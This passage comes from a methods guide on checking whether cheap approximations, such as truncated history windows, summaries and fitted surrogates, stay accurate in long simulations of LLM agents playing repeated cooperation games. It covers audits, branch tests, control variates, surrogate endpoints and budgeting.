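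A more serious limitation is that audited agents read the history the shortcut produced. In a group that has been peaceful for 400 rounds, an audit may correctly find that every agent would cooperate again, even if most full runs would have collapsed by round 200. The correction doesn't repair the history either. In the test with 12,300 queries, only 66 per cent of agents ended with the same opinion as in the reference run, and in each round agents read their neighbours' uncorrected opinions from the round before.

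Auditing every part of the run is better, because the two simulations can diverge only if the shortcut changes the probabilities of some decision. But small errors can add up over the 2,500 decisions in a five-agent, 500-round game. To guarantee that average cooperation stays within 10 points of the full run's, the average error in those probabilities would have to be below 0.00004, which no practical audit could establish.

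Zheng and colleagues checked for drift over eight rounds. The divergence peaked at 0.094 and ended at 0.015, so early errors didn't keep growing. However, every agent read the same news each round, such as a leaked safety report, which may have pulled both populations towards similar opinions. A repeated game has no such news to bring two diverging populations back together.

In the five-agent running example, auditing 5 per cent of the decisions in a 500-round game takes about 16 million tokens, a twentieth of what a full run takes. The team only has to keep the complete log, including the parts that the agents no longer see.

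### Branching from late states

An audit covers one decision at a time, so it can't show how the other agents would react. To see their reactions, the team can run a branch test from a late state, for example by saving a shortcut run at round 400 and continuing it with and without the full log. Ten rounds with the full log take about 10 million tokens, a thirtieth of a full run.

This can reveal problems that don't occur in any 50-round comparison. For example, a model may overlook parts of a 200,000-token record, or a summary may have lost a promise from round 3 by its fortieth rewrite. But the shortcut still produced the saved state, so the test has the same gap as an audit.

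Restoring the log can also provoke a reaction that a full run would not. Agents that have been limited to a 20-round window suddenly read about a betrayal in round 12 that they stopped punishing long ago. In a full run, they would have had 388 rounds to resolve it. A strong reaction shows that the omitted rounds can still influence the agents, but its size is a poor estimate of the shortcut's error.

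If the team can do even one long full run, it should save states from that run as well. Branches from rounds 100, 200, 300 and 400 would then start from histories that the full simulation produced, although the four states would not be independent observations because they come from the same game.

Min and colleagues also used branch tests to improve a shortcut. At each of 12 points, they wrote three summaries and scored them by how many more blocked or repeated actions followed than with the unsummarised events. A language model then compared the best and worst summaries and proposed new instructions for the summariser. They selected the version that did best in whole runs on a separate set of tasks. On the final test, it raised MiniMax-M3's success rate by about 6 percentage points to 77.1 per cent, still well below its full-history rate. It raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's rate by 38 percentage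 points to 84.5 per cent, 1.8 points above its full-history rate.

In a simulation, it would also be an error if agents did better with summaries than with the full history, though a gap this small could be chance. A team that tunes its summariser this way needs fresh branch points for the final check, since it has already used the old ones for tuning.

### Does the error grow?

If a shortcut's error is the same at 50, 100 and 200 rounds, it seems less likely to be large at 500. Min and colleagues' results show why it helps to check more than one length. They sorted their tasks by difficulty, and harder tasks produced longer histories. The table gives the drop in MiniMax-M3's success rate, in percentage points, when the agent could keep about 4,000 tokens instead of the full history.

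| | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 3.5 | 17.7 | 42.1 |
| Summaries | 7.9 | 20.8 | 15.1 |

Someone who tested only easy tasks would have chosen truncation, which did far worse than summaries on hard tasks. Extrapolating from easy and medium tasks would also have been misleading, because the loss from summaries more than doubled between easy and medium tasks, then shrank on hard ones. Hard tasks differ from easy ones in more than length, so these results are only a rough guide to what happens as one game gets longer.

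Suppose the team in the running example measures this trend by comparing 30 full runs with 30 window runs at each of 50, 100 and 200 rounds, and cooperation has a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs. Even if the error changes by the same amount with every doubling of the horizon, the 90 per cent interval for the error at 500 rounds is about ±15 percentage points. The full runs alone take about 2 billion tokens, enough for six full runs of 500 rounds. The comparison is a reasonable way to catch a shortcut that gets worse quickly, but it can't establish that the error stays within 10 percentage points or rule out a sudden collapse.

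Varying the amount of compression needs no full runs. If windows of 10, 20 and 40 rounds all give the same result at round 500, the extra history evidently makes little difference over that range. It may still matter with longer windows, as it did for Llama-3.3-70B in Liu and colleagues' Trust Game.

A short game can show whether repeated summarising loses agents' promises, if the summariser rewrites its text more often than usual. If it normally does so every ten rounds, a promise from round 3 goes through about 50 rewrites in a 500-round game. Rewriting every round puts the promise through nearly as many in 50 rounds, and the team can afford full runs of that length for comparison. The short game is an imperfect substitute for the long one because each rewrite has only one new round to absorb instead of ten.

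### A few long full runs and many cheap ones

Suppose the budget covers only eight full runs of 500 rounds. Their average is rather uncertain, but a technique called control variates can use shortcut runs to make it more precise. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) describes how engineers use this technique to combine a model that needs a lot of compute with models that need less.

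The researcher gives each full run a partner, which is a shortcut run with the same personas, starting conditions and random numbers, and then adds more shortcut runs without partners. If the partners cooperated less than shortcut runs usually do, the full runs were probably an uncooperative batch too, so the estimate moves up:

estimate = *Ȳ* + α(*X̄* − *X̄*ₚ)

*Ȳ* is the average of the full runs, *X̄*ₚ the average of their partners and *X̄* the average of all the shortcut runs. The best value of α is ρσ_Y/σ_X, where ρ is the correlation between partners, and σ_Y and σ_X are the standard deviations of the full and shortcut runs. With unlimited shortcut runs, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times that of the full runs alone. With *m* full runs and *M* shortcut runs, the factor is 1 − (1 − *m*/*M*)ρ².

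The two shortcut averages have the same expected value, so the correction is zero on average and the estimate stays unbiased however inaccurate the shortcut is. A shortcut that always adds 20 points to cooperation would not harm the estimate. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) point out in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* that the low-fidelity model can be consistently wrong as long as its results rise and fall with those of the high-fidelity one. The researcher therefore needs to show only that the two sets of results move together, not that the shortcut is accurate.

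For example, suppose eight full runs average 0.48, their partner window runs average 0.58, and all 38 window runs, including the partners, average 0.62. If ρ is 0.8 and both kinds of run have a standard deviation of 0.20, α is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.04, or about 0.51. The variance factor is 0.49 with 38 window runs and would be 0.36 with unlimited window runs. With the 38, the standard error falls from 0.071 to 0.050, which is what 16 full runs would give, but the compute used is that of 11 full runs.

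Whether this helps depends on the cost of each kind of run as well as on ρ. A window run in the example takes 8 per cent as many tokens as a full run. The survey's formula then gives a threshold of 0.52 for ρ, below which the team would do better to spend its whole budget on full runs. For the summaries in the earlier cost example, the threshold is about 0.30, ignoring the cost of writing them. A fitted surrogate costs so little per run that almost any correlation helps. With the cached prices assumed earlier, a full run costs only about a quarter more than a window run. The threshold rises to 0.99, so window runs are a waste of money.

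Estimating ρ is itself difficult. If eight pairs show a correlation of 0.8, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. Oliver, Simmons and Moser (2021), in *Extensions to Multifidelity Monte Carlo Methods for Simulations of Chaotic Systems*, note that the pilot runs can require a prohibitive amount of computation for chaotic systems. They avoid this by using estimates of the error from solving the same equations on a coarser grid, but nothing comparable exists for an agent's missing history. It's also safest to fix α and any fitted surrogate before the runs used in the estimate. *Control variates with neural surrogates for uncertainty quantification in kinetic equations* (2026) assumes this in its analysis.

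### Why paired runs drift apart

The correlation between partners depends partly on how much randomness they share. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had different language models use the same random numbers to choose each token. Models that assign the same probabilities then choose the same token. On standard benchmarks, this reduced the number of samples needed to compare two models by up to 75 per cent. An agent with a window and an agent with the full history are the same model reading different prompts, so the method should suit them if the researcher can control the model's random numbers.

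Both games need the same seeds, with a separate seed for each agent in each round. If each game ran on a single shared seed, a reply one token longer in one game would put the two out of step. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in disease simulations in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Once one run uses a random number that the other doesn't, every later number may be used for a different purpose. They gave each type of decision its own stream of numbers and matched the numbers by agent and time step, which cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold in some applications.

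Two games given the same random draws will still diverge if the games amplify differences. *Multilevel Monte Carlo Method for Ergodic SDEs without Contractivity* (Fang and Giles, 2018) studies pairs of simulated paths that receive the same random shocks. In some systems the paths converge, so the pairs stay close however long they run. In chaotic systems the gap can grow exponentially, until pairing is no better than independent runs. A cooperation game could behave like this if a defection goes unpunished in the full run but starts a cycle of retaliation in the paired shortcut run. If the correlation ρ were 0.9 at round 50 and halved every 50 rounds, it would be 0.45 at round 100 and below 0.01 at round 500. Correlation from shared personas should last longer, because the personas influence both games throughout.

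Fang and Giles add an artificial spring that pulls the two paths together, then reweight the results to remove its effect. For language-model agents, this would require nudging their replies and knowing the probability of each reply with and without the nudge. Without such a method, the shortcut runs are wasted if the correlation fades, but the estimate is still unbiased.

The correlation also has to hold for the result being studied. Chaudhuri and Willcox explain that, for a probability of failure, the correlation depends on whether the two models fail in the same cases. Contributions in paired games might be closely correlated even if different games collapse in the two models.

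If collapses are rare, importance sampling may be more useful. The researcher uses the shortcut runs to find where collapse is likely, concentrates full runs there, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose window runs collapse mostly in groups with two distrustful agents, and a tenth of all groups are like this. The researcher could give these groups half the full runs and count each run as 0.2 of a run. The other groups would get the remaining half, with each run counted as 1.8 runs. Those groups still need full runs because the full simulation may collapse in groups where the shortcut never does.

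### Short-term proxies

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about either, so they measure a short-term proxy instead. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out when this is justified. The treatment has to affect the proxy, the proxy has to predict the long-term outcome, and the treatment has to affect the outcome only through the proxy. The last condition is the hardest to meet. In symbols, it is P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*), where *Y* is the outcome, *S* the proxy and *Z* the treatment.

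Drugs for irregular heartbeats show what can go wrong when relying on a proxy. Heart-attack patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports a trial in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but the drugs also killed patients in some other way.

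A summary could do something similar in a cooperation game. If it leaves out old grudges, agents might retaliate less in the first 50 rounds, making the group look healthier. But if fear of retaliation had been deterring free-riders, cooperation could end up lower by round 500.

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine many proxies into one prediction. They use one dataset to estimate how early measurements relate to the long-term outcome, then apply that relationship to an experiment that has only the early measurements. The method requires that treatment is assigned at random, or as good as random, that Prentice's last condition holds for all the proxies together, and that early and late results are related in the same way in both datasets. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's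 effect over nine years.

Proxies add almost no work to a simulation study, because researchers can measure them in the short full runs. Good candidates are how often agents forgive a defection and how fast contributions recover afterwards, which may reveal more than the average contribution. It is harder to learn how these measures relate to behaviour at round 500. If the only long runs use the shortcut, researchers have to assume that early and late behaviour are related in the same way with the shortcut as without it, which is close to assuming that the shortcut works. A few long full runs can test the prediction, but short runs alone can't.

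### Games with a known answer

Researchers can calculate the long-run result of some simple games. Suppose each round has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that makes one agent contribute nothing. The agents follow a fixed rule of cooperating unless they can see an accident in the last 50 rounds. In the long run, they are willing to cooperate in 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent, of rounds. With a 20-round window, they are willing in 0.99²⁰, or 81.8 per cent.

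Averaged over the first 50 rounds, however, the figures are 79.0 per cent for the full history and 85.5 per cent for the window. Given enough runs, the shortcut would pass a 50-round comparison with a tolerance of 10 points, yet it would be wrong by 20 points over 500 rounds. A team can use such a game to test its checks before it spends anything on a language model. An audit with the full log restored should catch this error easily, because the accidents that dropped out of the window are still in the log, so if the audit software finds nothing, it has a bug.

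Real language models can also play games with a calculable result. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent sees only the previous round, an agent can face just four situations. A run that prompts the agent with only that round is a full run, because the rules let it see nothing else. The researcher can query the model a few hundred times in each situation and calculate the cooperation rate for a run of any length. Suppose the model cooperates 98 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 30 per cent after its partner alone defected, 60 per cent after it alone defected and 10 per cent after mutual defection. Its long-run cooperation rate is 73 per cent. If a surrogate matches the last three rates but cooperates 97 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, its long-run rate is 66 per cent, so a one-point error in one of the four rates produces a seven-point error in the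 long-run rate.

Itkin worked out a case of this kind for surrogates that replace a whole population with one average agent. Each agent responds to a signal that it perceives with some random error. If the response is a straight line, these errors cancel out and the surrogate keeps improving as the population grows. If the response is curved, the improvement stops at a population of about

*N*\* = 4*A*′²/(*A*″²σ²),

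where *A*′ and *A*″ are the slope and curvature of the response and σ is the typical size of the errors in perception. For decisions about work in EconAgent's simulated economy, the formula gave 29 agents. In Itkin's simulations, the error was indeed already flat at the predicted 0.018 between 100 and 3,200 agents. For decisions about spending, the limit was about 25,000.

Games with known answers take very little computation, and they catch programming mistakes, badly fitted surrogates and checks that are too weak. They can't show how a language model will use 500 rounds of promises and insults, because any game simple enough to solve leaves out such exchanges.

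### Dividing a budget

Suppose a team wants to use the 20-round window for 500 rounds of the five-agent public goods game. It has 5 billion tokens for checks, enough for about 16 full runs. The split below is an illustration and ignores discounts for cached text. It covers one institution, so comparing two would take about twice as many tokens.

| Check | What the team runs | Million tokens |
|---|---|---|
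| Known-answer games | The accident game and the four-situation game | Under 1 |
| Short comparison | 70 full and 70 window runs of 50 rounds | 365 |
| Growth of the error | 30 of each at 100 rounds and 12 of each at 200 | 1,232 |
| Long pairs | 6 full and 30 window runs of 500 rounds | 2,615 |
| Audits | 125 decisions in each of 20 long window runs | 313 |
| Branches from window runs | 10 states at round 400, with 3 ten-round continuations per branch | 319 |
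| Branches from full runs | 6 states at round 400, with 2 ten-round continuations per branch | 128 |
| Short-term proxies | Measured in the runs above | 0 |
| Reserve | | 28 |

The team should start with the known-answer games and the short comparison, which uses TOST with a margin of 10 points. A shortcut that clearly fails at this stage doesn't need further testing. The long window runs should come next, because the audits and the first set of branches depend on them and need far less compute than the six long full runs.

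Those six runs take more than a third of the budget, and they still can't show that the window is accurate to within 10 points. If paired runs have a correlation of 0.6 and each kind of run has a standard deviation of 0.20, the six pairs have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a 25-point error and about the same chance of missing a 10-point error.

A team with less money should cut the 100-round and 200-round comparisons first. They take a quarter of the budget, and the team would still have to extrapolate from them to estimate cooperation at round 500, which the long pairs measure directly.
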